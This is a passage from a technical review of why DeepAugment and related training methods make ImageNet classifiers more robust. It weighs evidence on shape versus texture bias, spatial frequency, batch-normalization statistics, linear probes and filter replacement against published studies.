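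Much of this disorder comes from differences in clean accuracy. Dividing rendition accuracy by clean accuracy puts the networks almost in order of shape bias, with ratios from 0.47 for the baseline to 0.67 for Stylized ImageNet. The ratios are useful only for ranking, because clean accuracy covers all 1,000 classes and ImageNet-R only 200. They suggest that networks with more shape bias lose less accuracy when texture changes, but that the training methods that raise shape bias most also lower clean accuracy so much that rendition accuracy improves little or not at all. DeepAugment raises shape bias moderately without lowering clean accuracy.

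Networks with a higher shape bias are not consistently more robust to corruptions. The adversarially trained network has one of the highest shape biases in the table but keeps the smallest share of its accuracy on corrupted images.

Gavrikov and Keuper reached a similar conclusion from all 48 networks. Among those without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on a group of tests using renditions, sketches and stylized images, but not on their group of robustness tests, which includes ImageNet-C. Part of the first correlation is built in, because the stylized images, like the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias, have had their texture replaced. Across all the networks, higher shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs.

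Shape bias and accuracy appear more closely linked when only augmentation methods are compared. Across the 12 augmented networks in their tables, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.58 on renditions and 0.60 on corruptions, rising to 0.96 and 0.82 without the network trained on noisy images. However, removing an outlier after seeing the data inflates the correlation, and several of the 12 networks are variants of one another. The correlation could also have a common cause, since a stronger augmentation might increase shape bias and robustness separately. Separating these effects requires training networks in which one increases without the other.

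### More shape bias without more robustness

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) trained networks to have a stronger shape bias, working mainly with a ResNet-18 and 20 ImageNet classes. They mainly used edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of an image's outlines produced by a separate network. Edge maps contain shape but no texture or colour, so training on them should increase shape bias without exposing the network to varied textures.

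One study combined edge maps, photographs and style transfer in several ways to make training images. Each augmented network trained first on its own kind of image and then on a mixture of those images and ordinary photographs. All of these networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so unequal clean accuracy does not confound comparisons between them. The study measured shape bias by counting the networks' decisions on 100 cue-conflict images.

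| Training images, besides photographs | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Mean accuracy on corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape decisions but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network, which trained on equal blends of a photograph and a stylized edge map, made only 22 shape decisions. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that the increase in shape bias is mostly a by-product. They think the best augmentation changes an image's appearance in many ways but keeps it close to a natural photograph. Using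 other ImageNet photographs instead of paintings as the source of style worked nearly as well.

A difference in loss weights weakens the comparison with edge maps. In the second phase of training, Mummadi and colleagues weighted the loss on edge maps and stylized edge maps at only 0.01, because a larger weight reduced clean accuracy. The edge-map network therefore learned almost entirely from unaltered photographs in that phase, while the network trained on stylized photographs continued to learn from them at full weight. The low weight did not apply to the network trained on edge maps and then on stylized photographs, but that network saw stylized photographs only in the second phase.

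The result for blended images is harder to dismiss, because they gave at least as much robustness as stylized photographs with fewer shape decisions. A ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern. Its accuracy on corruptions was 78.1% with blended images and 78.2% with stylized photographs, but it made 102 shape decisions out of 400 with the former and 141 with the latter. Edge maps followed by stylized photographs again produced the most shape decisions (209) and lower accuracy on corruptions (72.3%).

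These results are evidence against texture bias as the explanation for DeepAugment's gains on ImageNet-C. The blends also resemble the images that AugMix and Noise2Net make. However, Mummadi and colleagues did not test DeepAugment itself or renditions, where the texture argument is strongest.

### Texture or local shape?

The first step of the argument, that baseline networks rely on texture, is also disputed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticize the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Style transfer copies colours and small contours along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture covers more of the image than the object does. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. More generally, a network may prefer one cue in a conflict because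 that cue is more conspicuous, yet still depend on the other in ordinary photographs.

Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. To suppress shape, they cut the image into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid destroys the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. They tested networks and 20 people on 800 photographs in 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

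| Observer | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic augmentation | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

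Comparing 28% with 80% overstates the difference, because the two manipulations were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling on the finer grid left only about 18% of the shape. A filter that removed four-fifths of the texture might have hurt the network's performance much more. Shuffling also adds straight edges between the squares, which were not in the original photographs.

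The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since both sets of results are consistent with a network that recognizes small pieces of objects and makes little use of how they fit together. Geirhos and colleagues claimed that networks use local texture instead of global shape, and the basic ResNet-50 did keep 83% of its accuracy after the larger squares were shuffled. But the texture images of man-made objects that Geirhos and colleagues used often showed many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. A network that classifies such an image as "bottle" may be recognizing small bottles, which Burgert and colleagues would count as local shape.

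The argument for DeepAugment still holds under this change of wording. DeepAugment distorts fine edges as well as surfaces, so a network trained on its images cannot depend as heavily on the exact appearance of small parts. This remains untested, because Burgert and colleagues' main comparison contains no DeepAugment network. Their ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe depended much less on local shape than the basic one, but the modern recipe changes the regularization and length of training as well as the augmentation.

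Training can also affect the results of the two tests differently. The modern recipe that Burgert and colleagues used is one of several proposed in a 2021 paper. Of the 48 networks that Gavrikov and Keuper tested, the one with the lowest shape bias, 0.13, was trained with a recipe from the same paper. Apparently, a recipe can make a network less dependent on local detail without making it classify by outline when the two conflict. The rise in shape bias with DeepAugment is therefore not enough to show that the network tolerates the loss of local detail better.

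Texture is also more useful for some tasks than for others. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images, where fields and housing differ mainly in surface pattern, lost much more accuracy when texture was suppressed. An augmentation that distorts texture could remove useful information from such images.

### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is another way to describe the detail in an image, without deciding what counts as texture. It is the number of times brightness rises and falls across the image. A smooth change from dark on the left to light in the middle and back to dark on the right is one cycle. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest stripes, with alternating dark and light columns, make 112 cycles. Any image is a sum of such striped patterns with different widths, directions and strengths. In a photograph of a zebra, the pale body against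 dark grass is mostly low frequency, the stripes are medium frequency and the individual hairs are high frequency.

Blurring removes high frequencies. White noise adds the same amount at every frequency on average, but photographs contain much less at high frequencies than at low ones, so noise drowns out fine detail first. Gavrikov and Keuper cite a Fourier analysis by Yin and colleagues (2019) as showing that most common corruptions mainly affect high frequencies. Fog, however, mostly changes low frequencies because it lays a smooth haze over the picture. Lower contrast weakens every frequency by the same factor.

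These differences suggest why training on noise may help with noise and not with fog. A network can reduce its loss on noisy images by ignoring high frequencies and depending more on low ones. It is then more vulnerable when fog disturbs the low frequencies or low contrast weakens them, and could do worse than before. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained with speckle noise partly fits this prediction, since its error fell sharply on noise but stayed the same on fog instead of rising. Adversarial training also makes networks depend more on low frequencies, and Gavrikov and Keuper note that adversarially trained networks do poorly on images with reduced contrast.

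### Frequencies in the DeepAugment network

Gavrikov and Keuper tested which frequencies their networks can use by filtering the ImageNet validation images. A low-pass filter with a cutoff of 30% keeps the lowest 30% of frequencies in each direction, or about 9% of all frequency components (0.3 × 0.3). A high-pass filter with the same cutoff keeps the rest, leaving a faint image that people can hardly recognize. For each type of filter, they scored a network by dividing its accuracy on filtered images by its accuracy on clean images, averaged over cutoffs of 10, 20, 30 and 40%.

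| Training (ResNet-50) | Low-frequency score | High-frequency score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| AugMix | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| DeepAugment | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| PRIME | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Noisy images | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Strongest adversarial training | 0.78 | 0.00 |

DeepAugment raises both the low-frequency and high-frequency scores, while training on noisy images and adversarial training raise only the low-frequency score. Multiplying the scores by clean accuracy gives DeepAugment an average accuracy of about 59% on low-pass images, compared with 48% for the baseline, and about 5% on high-pass images, compared with roughly 1%. DeepAugment therefore seems to let the network use a wider range of frequencies, rather than simply shifting its reliance from fine detail to coarse structure. This would help explain why it improves accuracy on fog and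 contrast corruptions as well as on noise.

The filtered images are also unusual, so a network that handles unusual images well in general would score higher on both tests. The low-frequency score partly measures robustness to blur, which DeepAugment was already known to improve. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that high-frequency accuracy might come from shortcuts, meaning accidental regularities in the dataset that identify a class. But networks with higher high-frequency scores also tended to do better on several quite different test sets, which Gavrikov and Keuper consider unlikely if shortcuts were the whole explanation.

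Low-frequency scores cannot be used as a measure of shape bias. The two correlated across the 48 networks (r = 0.66), but the network trained only on Stylized ImageNet had the highest shape bias (0.81) and a low-frequency score of 0.56, below the baseline's. Sharp outlines contain high frequencies, so a network can use shape and still fail on blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues had already found this weakness. Their network trained on stylized images did worse than the ordinary one on only one of their distortions, low-pass filtering.

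Filtering removes frequencies. The opposite test adds noise at selected frequencies and records how far accuracy falls, which gives a map of the network's sensitivity. Gavrikov and Keuper did this with grayscale, low-contrast images:

1. Add noise confined to a narrow range of frequencies, at several strengths.
2. Divide the accuracy by the accuracy on the same images without noise.
3. Mark the combinations of frequency and strength where the result falls below a threshold.
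4. Fit a bell-shaped curve to the marked region. Its width is the range of frequencies at which noise does the most harm, which they call the critical band.

People have a critical band about one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is twice its lowest. The networks' fitted widths, presumably also in octaves, were 5.7 for the baseline, 5.5 for DeepAugment, 4.7 for AugMix and 4.7 for DeepAugment and AugMix combined, so DeepAugment hardly narrows the band. Peak sensitivity to noise fell from 1.00 for the baseline to 0.72 with DeepAugment and 0.63 with the combination, which agrees with the good results of both on noisy images.

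These values are rough. AugMix, PRIME and several other networks have identical fitted widths, centres and peaks, so the test apparently cannot detect small differences. Gavrikov and Keuper themselves suspect a problem with the peak measure, because it equals 1 for most networks.

### What a layer contains and what the classifier uses

The tests of shape, texture and frequency all measure the network's final decision. If that decision is biased toward texture, the network may have no shape features, or it may have them but give them little weight. According to Burgert and colleagues, earlier work found that the deeper layers of such networks contain shape features that the classifier does not consistently use.

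An experiment by Mummadi and colleagues also favours the second possibility. They took their trained ResNet-18 and froze all its convolutions. They then retrained only the parameters of its normalization layers, which multiply each channel by one learned number and add another:

output = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the layer computes, and γ and β are the two learned numbers. Retraining γ and β can strengthen, weaken or shift a channel, but it cannot change the filters.

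After retraining on stylized images, the network originally trained on ordinary photographs classified 130 of 400 cue-conflict images by shape, up from 63. Among the 100 images whose texture also belonged to one of its 20 classes, the number it classified by texture fell from 39 to 13. Its accuracy on stylized images rose from 42% to 68%. Retraining on a corruption also raised accuracy on that corruption, from 43% to 77% for Gaussian blur and from 61% to 83% for speckle noise. These figures do not measure robustness to unfamiliar images, because the network was retrained and tested on the same kind of corruption. Mummadi and colleagues take the results as evidence that an ordinary network already contains shape features and robust features but gives them little weight.

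That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the experiment allows. The network has normalization layers throughout, most of them followed by ReLU. Changing β alters which activations ReLU sets to zero, and changing γ alters how the next convolution combines its inputs. Later layers can therefore compute new features with the original filters. The experiment shows that an ordinary network's filters are sufficient for more shape-based and more robust decisions, but not that any single layer already contained the necessary features in a form the classifier could read.

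It remains unclear whether training with DeepAugment produces new filters or mostly reweights existing ones. A direct test would freeze the baseline's convolutions, retrain its normalization parameters on DeepAugment's images, and measure both shape bias and accuracy on ImageNet-R. If the retrained model showed most of DeepAugment's gain, new filters would not be necessary for it. If shape bias rose but accuracy on ImageNet-R did not, that would be evidence against the fourth step of the texture argument.

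## Where shifted images go wrong inside the network, and what repairs them

Corrupting an image can change a classifier's prediction only by changing the network's intermediate activations. Researchers can therefore trace these changes from layer to layer, repair one part of the network, and check whether accuracy recovers.

### The displacement of a layer

With h(x) again as a layer's activations for an image x, and c(x) as a corrupted copy of that image, the layer's displacement is

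d(x) = h(c(x)) − h(x)

If a layer's activations are (2, 0, 1) for a dog and (2, 3, 1) for the same dog in fog, the displacement is (0, 3, 0), which has size 3 and lies entirely in the second activation. Whether it causes an error depends on how much weight the later layers give to that activation.

Yang and colleagues measured displacement one channel at a time in a pretrained ResNet-18. They divided the change in a channel's map by the change in the image:

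ratio = ‖map for c(x) − map for x‖ / ‖c(x) − x‖

They counted a channel as robust if its ratio was below a chosen threshold. Under both Gaussian noise and fog, the share of robust channels was highest near the start of the network and fell at each deeper point they measured. They report the same pattern for the other 13 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

However, the damage may not grow with depth. The ratio compares the displacement with the change in the pixels, whereas relative movement, defined earlier, compares it with the distance between different photographs at the same layer. Yang and colleagues say their norm is normalized, but unless the normalization removes differences in scale between layers, those differences could explain some of the decline.

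Yang and colleagues then tested whether the stable channels matter. They ranked the channels in the stem (the layers before stage 1) by their average ratio under one corruption, kept the more stable half and set the others to zero, then did the reverse. In each case they trained a new linear classifier on clean images and measured how much accuracy it lost on corrupted ones. Accuracy fell less with the stable half, both at intermediate depths and at the end of the network, across the 15 corruptions.

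The experiment alters the features directly, but it has three weaknesses. A smaller drop in accuracy does not mean higher final accuracy, since a classifier that falls from 50% to 40% drops less than one that falls from 70% to 50%. A channel that hardly responds to any image also has a very low ratio. Yang and colleagues picked the channels using the same corruption they then tested.

### Stored statistics that no longer fit

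Batch normalization is a likely place for displacement to do harm, because it relies on statistics stored during training. During training, each batch normalization layer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel over all positions and all images in the minibatch, and applies the formula given earlier, γ · (a − μ) / σ + β, to each activation a. The layer also keeps running averages of the means and variances. After training, it uses these averages for every image, so that the prediction for one image does not depend on the others in the batch.

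Suppose a channel in the first layer detects edges, and its batch normalization uses a stored mean of 0 and a stored standard deviation of 2, with γ = 1 and β = −1. A strong edge in a clean photograph produces an activation of 4, so the output is 4/2 − 1 = 1, which passes through ReLU unchanged. Halving the image's contrast halves the activation to 2. The output is now 2/2 − 1 = 0, so the channel no longer detects the edge. But halving the contrast also halves the channel's standard deviation to 1. If batch normalization used this value instead of the stored one, the output would be 2/1 − 1 = 1, as before.

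Noise is harder to undo, because new statistics return the channel to its usual range but cannot separate edges from noise. Suppose noise that follows a bell curve adds random values with a variance of 5 to the same channel. This raises the channel's variance from 4 to 9, and its standard deviation from 2 to 3. In a flat part of the image, where the clean activation is 0, the output with the stored standard deviation of 2 now rises above zero about 19% of the time, and the next layer receives these outputs as false edges. Correcting the standard deviation to 3 reduces this to about 9%, but it also reduces the average output for a real edge, before ReLU, from 1 to 0.33.

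### Re-estimating the statistics on corrupted images

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) replaced the stored means and variances with values computed from the test images, without changing any weights or using any labels. For ImageNet-C, they computed separate statistics for each corruption and severity, from thousands of images at a time. Lower is better in every column of the table.

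| Network | mCE, stored statistics | mCE, re-estimated | ImageNet-R error, stored (%) | ImageNet-R error, re-estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, baseline | 76.7 | 62.2 | 63.8 | 59.9 |
| + Stylized ImageNet | 69.3 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| + AugMix | 65.3 | 51.0 | 59.0 | 55.8 |
| + DeepAugment | 60.4 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 52.5 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 48.9 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 38.0 | 47.9 | 44.0 |

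Re-estimation improves the baseline by 14.5 points without any training, bringing it within two points of the DeepAugment network with its stored statistics. Much of the damage corruptions do to an ordinary ResNet-50 is therefore reversible. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the features the network relies on are still present in the corrupted images. The earlier experiment where Mummadi and colleagues retrained γ and β supports the same conclusion, but re-estimation is stronger evidence because it involves no learning from labels.

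Re-estimation has an advantage that DeepAugment does not have, which is access to other images with the same corruption. To reduce the number it needs, Schneider and colleagues blended the old and new values:

mean used = N/(N + n) · stored mean + n/(N + n) · new mean

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of test images, and N sets how much to trust the stored values. With N = 16 and a single test image, the new mean has a weight of 1/17, or about 6%. Adapting to one image at a time in this way lowered the baseline's mCE to 71.4. Without the stored values, about eight images were enough to do better than the unadapted network, and the benefit levelled off after 16 to 32.

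For re-estimation to help much, the images also have to share a shift. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, re-estimation lowered the baseline's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. It lowered the error from 78.2% to 76.0% on ObjectNet, whose photographs differ from ImageNet's in many unrelated ways, and left it above 99% on ImageNet-A. Schneider and colleagues take this to mean that the main problem on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A is in the features.

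Batch normalization does not cause the fragility either. Schneider and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with group normalization, which computes its statistics from each image alone, and another with Fixup, an initialization that makes normalization layers unnecessary. Their mCEs were 72.4 and 72.0, slightly better than the baseline with stored statistics but about ten points worse than the baseline with re-estimated statistics. Corruptions probably shift the activations of these networks too, but they have no stored means and variances to correct.

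### What remains of DeepAugment's advantage

Re-estimating each channel's mean and variance on corrupted images lowers the DeepAugment network's mCE by about 11 points and the combined network's by 8.2. Re-estimation would have no effect if these statistics were the same on corrupted images as on clean ones, so corruptions still displace both networks' activations, in ways that shifting and rescaling each channel can partly repair.

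These improvements are smaller than the baseline's 14.5 points. The augmented networks have less error to remove, and augmentation might also prevent some of the displacement. Re-estimation removes 19% of the baseline's mCE, 18% of the DeepAugment network's and 15% of the combined network's. By this measure, training with DeepAugment alone hardly reduces the problem of wrong statistics.

After re-estimation, the stored statistics can no longer explain the differences between the networks. DeepAugment's advantage over the baseline falls from 16.3 points to 12.8, and the combination's falls from 23.1 to 16.8, so each keeps about three-quarters of its gain. AugMix keeps nearly all of its advantage (11.2 of 11.4 points). Most of the benefit of these methods therefore probably comes from the learned weights, which include the filters, γ and β, and the final linear layer. Re-estimation cannot show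 which of these matters most.

On renditions, DeepAugment's advantage grows from 6.0 to 7.4 points when both networks use re-estimated statistics, so better-fitting stored statistics cannot explain why it helps. The absolute gains on ImageNet-R are harder to interpret than those on ImageNet-C because ImageNet-R contains only 200 of the 1,000 classes, and the new statistics may reflect the different mix of objects as well as the different styles.

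Re-estimation gave almost no benefit to networks pretrained on Instagram images. It lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7, but the pretrained version went only from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger pretrained network got slightly worse (45.7 to 47.3). Schneider and colleagues infer that training on far more data can largely remove the shift in means and variances. Re-estimation still improved the ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix by more than six points, so heavy augmentation apparently stabilizes a network's statistics less than a much larger dataset does.

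### Which layers shift most

To locate the shift, Schneider and colleagues computed a distance between the stored and the re-estimated statistics. For a single channel, its square is

distance² = [(μ_new − μ_stored)² + (σ_new − σ_stored)²] / σ_stored²

In a baseline ResNet-50, the distance was largest near the beginning and end of the network, especially in the shortcut projections, where the feature maps change size. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the early shifts come from superficial changes, such as brightness and contrast, and that the late ones involve higher-level features. This pattern is an average over corruptions for a network trained without heavy augmentation, so a network trained with DeepAugment could show a different one.

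A large distance means that a layer's statistics have changed, but it doesn't measure how much of the damage can be repaired. In the edge detector example, halving the contrast lowers the standard deviation from 2 to 1 and adding noise raises it from 2 to 3, so both give a squared distance of 0.25. Re-estimating the statistics completely repairs the loss of contrast but not the noise. In the real network, the average distance over all layers correlated well with the error rate, especially among corruptions of the same family. It also correlated with the errors that remained after re-estimation, which suggests that stronger shifts do damage beyond changing each channel's mean and variance.

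### Separate statistics for clean and augmented images

Heavy augmentation also affects the batch normalization statistics during training, because each minibatch mixes clean and altered images. A third of the images in DeepAugment's training set are clean. Suppose a channel has a mean of 3 on clean images and 0 on distorted ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. The mixture then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.73. Before the learned scale γ and shift β are applied, an average clean activation becomes (3 − 1)/1.73 = 1.15 and an average distorted one becomes (0 − 1)/1.73 = −0.58. The later layers have to recognize the same object from activations in two different ranges.

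Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, ran into difficulties of this kind with a harder version of AugMix. AugMix draws its blending weights at random, while AugMax searches for the weights that maximize the classifier's loss:

(m*, w*) = the m and w that maximize L(f(blend of x with weights m and w), y)

Here f is the classifier and y is the correct label. The classifier trains on the clean image and on this worst-case blend, with a consistency loss like AugMix's.

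Wang and colleagues illustrated the difference using the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only flips and shifts. AugMix moved images in many directions but seldom close to another class. An adversarial attack moved them to the borders between classes, but into a small region. AugMax spread images widely and often moved them near the borders. The illustration covers 300 images from each of three classes and does not test the idea.

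Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary network trained with AugMax did only slightly better than one trained with AugMix. They attributed this to the greater variety of the features and designed a normalization layer that splits the channels in half. One half goes through instance normalization, which computes a mean and standard deviation from each image alone. The other half goes through batch normalization with separate statistics for clean and AugMax images. In the example above, separate statistics would turn an average activation for either kind of image into 0.

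With this layer, AugMax beat the best earlier methods by 3.03% on CIFAR-10-C, 3.49% on CIFAR-100-C and 1.82% on Tiny ImageNet-C, but by only 0.71% on ImageNet-C. Normalization can therefore limit what a network gains from strong augmentation, though perhaps not by much on ImageNet. The new layer adds both instance normalization and separate statistics, and instance normalization could help on its own because it corrects a loss of contrast in each image without stored values.

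### Linear probes on unfamiliar images

Renditions have no clean copies, so researchers cannot compute a displacement for them. Instead, they can train a linear probe on a layer's activations for some of the renditions and test it on the rest. If the probe is accurate, the layer separates the classes, even when the network's own final layer does not use that separation.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, used such probes to study the tunnel effect. According to this hypothesis, the early layers of a large network build features useful for many kinds of images. The later layers, called the tunnel, compress these features towards the training classes and lose information that would help with other images. Harun and colleagues trained 64 networks on ImageNet-100, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and placed a probe at every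 layer. They tested each network on eight other datasets, including ImageNet-R and collections of flowers, birds and aircraft, using 8,604 probes in all.

Their main score compares the last layer before the classifier with the best layer:

retained = 100 × (probe accuracy at the last layer / probe accuracy at the best layer)

If a probe on bird photographs reaches 60% accuracy at layer 12 and 45% at the last layer, the network retains 75% of its layer 12 accuracy. Networks trained with augmentation retained an average of 78.4% across 256 matched pairs of results, compared with 64.3% for those trained without it. In one network, augmentation moved the start of the tunnel from layer 14 to layer 22.

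The augmentation consisted only of random crops and horizontal flips, which the baseline network in the DeepAugment comparisons also receives. The result therefore suggests that varied training images help the late layers keep useful information, but it does not measure what heavy augmentation adds. Some augmented networks also trained for fewer epochs than their comparison networks, such as 80 instead of 100 for ResNet-18. Longer training cannot explain the benefit in those cases, but shorter training might have limited the compression.

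Depth, image size and the number of classes matter too. An 11-layer VGG network retained 89.2% on average and a 17-layer one 69.4%. Every network trained on CIFAR had a tunnel, while the effect was much weaker on ImageNet-100 with larger images. Many layer-by-layer studies of augmentation use CIFAR, so their findings about late layers may not apply to ImageNet.

Harun and colleagues also probed eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset. Most had no tunnel, but both ResNet-50s had a weak one. One of them was trained with mixup, CutMix, random erasing and AutoAugment, so fairly strong augmentation does not always remove the tunnel.

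Probes could also help explain DeepAugment's gain on renditions. Researchers could train them on part of ImageNet-R, using features from the end of each stage in several DeepAugment networks and several baselines. If the DeepAugment probes were more accurate from stage 2 onwards, the networks' features would differ early. If the probes were equally accurate at every stage, the gain would have to come from the final layers weighing similar information differently.

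### Replacing unstable filters

Suppress and Diversify, the method of Yang and colleagues mentioned earlier, does not add a similarity term to the loss. Instead, it scores the first filters between epochs, early in training:

1. Make altered copies of a batch of clean images by changing the contrast and adding noise.
2. Run the clean and altered images through the stem and measure how similar the outputs are, by default with CKA.
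3. Add a bonus that grows from one epoch to the next, because filters that have trained for longer usually distinguish the classes better.
4. Store the current filters if their total score is the highest so far.
5. After the last of five such rounds, keep the more stable half of the stored filters and replace the others with altered copies of these.

The new filters then stay fixed while the rest of the network trains as usual. Each table cell gives the value for networks trained without the method, then the value for those trained with it.

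| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C | mCE on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7 → 74.5 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7 → 79.5 | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 84.0 → 82.9 | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 |
| VGG-19 | 73.9 → 75.9 | 81.6 → 79.7 | 84.6 → 81.1 |

On an ordinary ResNet-50, the method lowers mCE by 4.3 points, about a quarter of DeepAugment's gain, and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points. This network and the baseline train on the same images for the same time, so neither extra data nor longer training can explain the difference. Chance doesn't explain it either, since a ResNet-18 trained with the method on eight random seeds reached between 34.2% and 37.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 32.9% for the baseline.

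Changing the first filters can therefore make a network more robust, but it is less certain that their stability is the reason. Selecting stable filters without replacing the others raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C only from 32.9% to 33.5%, while also replacing the others with altered copies raised it to 34.8%. How the copies were altered made little difference. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 35.5% with uniform noise added to the filters' weights and 35.6% with shuffling and flipping. A control that replaced a randomly chosen half of the filters would separate the effect of stability from that of simply disturbing the filters early in training.

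The distortions used for scoring may also favour ImageNet-C, which includes noise and contrast changes. When Yang and colleagues scored with colour changes instead, the ResNet-18 reached only 33.2%. The choice of distortions may be one reason the ResNet-50 improves much less on ImageNet-C̄. With the modern recipe, the ResNet-50's corruption error fell from 67.5 to 57.0 on Gaussian noise and from 80.7 to 54.7 on pixelation, but rose from 48.8 to 52.5 on fog.

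The method worked best on the stem. It helped less when applied deeper in the ResNet-18, and at the deepest position tested it lowered ImageNet-C accuracy to 30.6%. Yang and colleagues conclude that unstable features need to be removed before they spread to later layers. However, clean accuracy also fell at the deepest position, from 69.2% to 66.5%. Deep filters probably need more than five epochs to become useful, so holding them fixed that early could do harm whether or not they are stable.

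Another of their results suggests that much of the stable filters' benefit may come from keeping the later layers' means and variances close to their stored values. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, with normalization statistics re-estimated, a network trained without the method reached 31.5% accuracy and one trained with it reached 31.9%. Without re-estimation, the method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.5 points, averaged over all severities. The comparison is rough because the test settings differ. Re-estimation removes only about a fifth of DeepAugment's advantage, so DeepAugment probably works differently.

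### Retraining part of a network

Yang and colleagues mention surgical fine-tuning, a 2022 method by Lee and colleagues, among the strategies that make a network more robust by fine-tuning parts of it. Researchers could use the same idea to help locate DeepAugment's effect, retraining one stage of a trained baseline at a time on DeepAugment's images with the other stages fixed, then testing each version on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. If retraining stage 1 alone gave most of the gain on corruptions but little of the gain on renditions, the two gains would probably depend on different layers.

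Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner's transplant of convolutions, described earlier, comes close to such a test, but they trained and tested on the same distortions. DeepAugment's gains are on images that differ from its training images, at least in how they were made.

### More images or longer training

None of these repairs separates the effect of DeepAugment's distortions from the effect of its larger training set. Re-estimation does not change the weights, so the remaining 12.8-point advantage still includes any effect the extra training had on them.

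Longer training alone is unlikely to produce DeepAugment's result. Yang and colleagues trained that ResNet-50 with the modern recipe, which uses 600 epochs instead of 90 and adds mixup, CutMix and several other augmentations. It reached an mCE of 66.5, compared with 60.4 for DeepAugment. The comparison is rough, because some other part of the recipe could have made the network less robust to corruptions.

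Adding more images of the same kind probably isn't enough either. In probe experiments by Harun and colleagues, increasing the number of training images per class from 100 to 700 had a relatively small effect on how much information the late layers retained, while increasing the number of classes had a large effect. These experiments tested new datasets rather than corruptions, and the added images were real photographs. Still, the result suggests that variety matters more than quantity, which would favour DeepAugment's distorted copies over extra copies of the clean images.

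### Detecting unknown classes

Some unfamiliar images show objects that belong to none of the classifier's classes. A good system should reject these but still accept a blurred or painted dog. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) studied how the training method affects this ability in 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The methods included data augmentation, adversarial training, contrastive learning and modern training recipes.

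They tested 21 detectors, each of which scores images using a trained network's outputs, activations or gradients, on eight sets of images from outside ImageNet's classes. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random image from a known class scores higher than a random image from an unknown class. Random guessing would give an area of 0.5.

Among networks with clean accuracy below the baseline's 76.2%, many of them adversarially trained, the more accurate ones were better at detecting unknown classes (Spearman's ρ = 0.38). Among networks at or above 76.2%, the more accurate ones were slightly worse at it (ρ = −0.08). This second correlation is close to zero, and it can be statistically significant only because each network contributes many data points, one for every combination of detector and test set. The results are good evidence that raising clean accuracy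 above the baseline's does not reliably improve detection, but weak evidence that it makes detection worse.

Krumpl and colleagues found that mixup, CutMix and one of the modern recipes compress the features and narrow the range of the highest class scores, so that known and unknown images overlap more. Performance dropped most for detectors that rely on the network's outputs, and was steadier for those based on distances between features or on activation statistics.

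These correlations use accuracy on clean images, so they do not show whether features that help with corruptions and renditions also help with detection. Suppose a detector rejects any image whose features are too far from those of the training images. In the baseline network, a blurred dog and an unknown animal are both at a distance of 6, so the detector cannot separate them. If augmentation brings the blurred dog to 3 and leaves the unknown animal at 6, both classification and detection improve. But if the network has learned to ignore the texture that distinguished the unknown animal from a dog, both may end up at 3, and the detector still cannot separate them.
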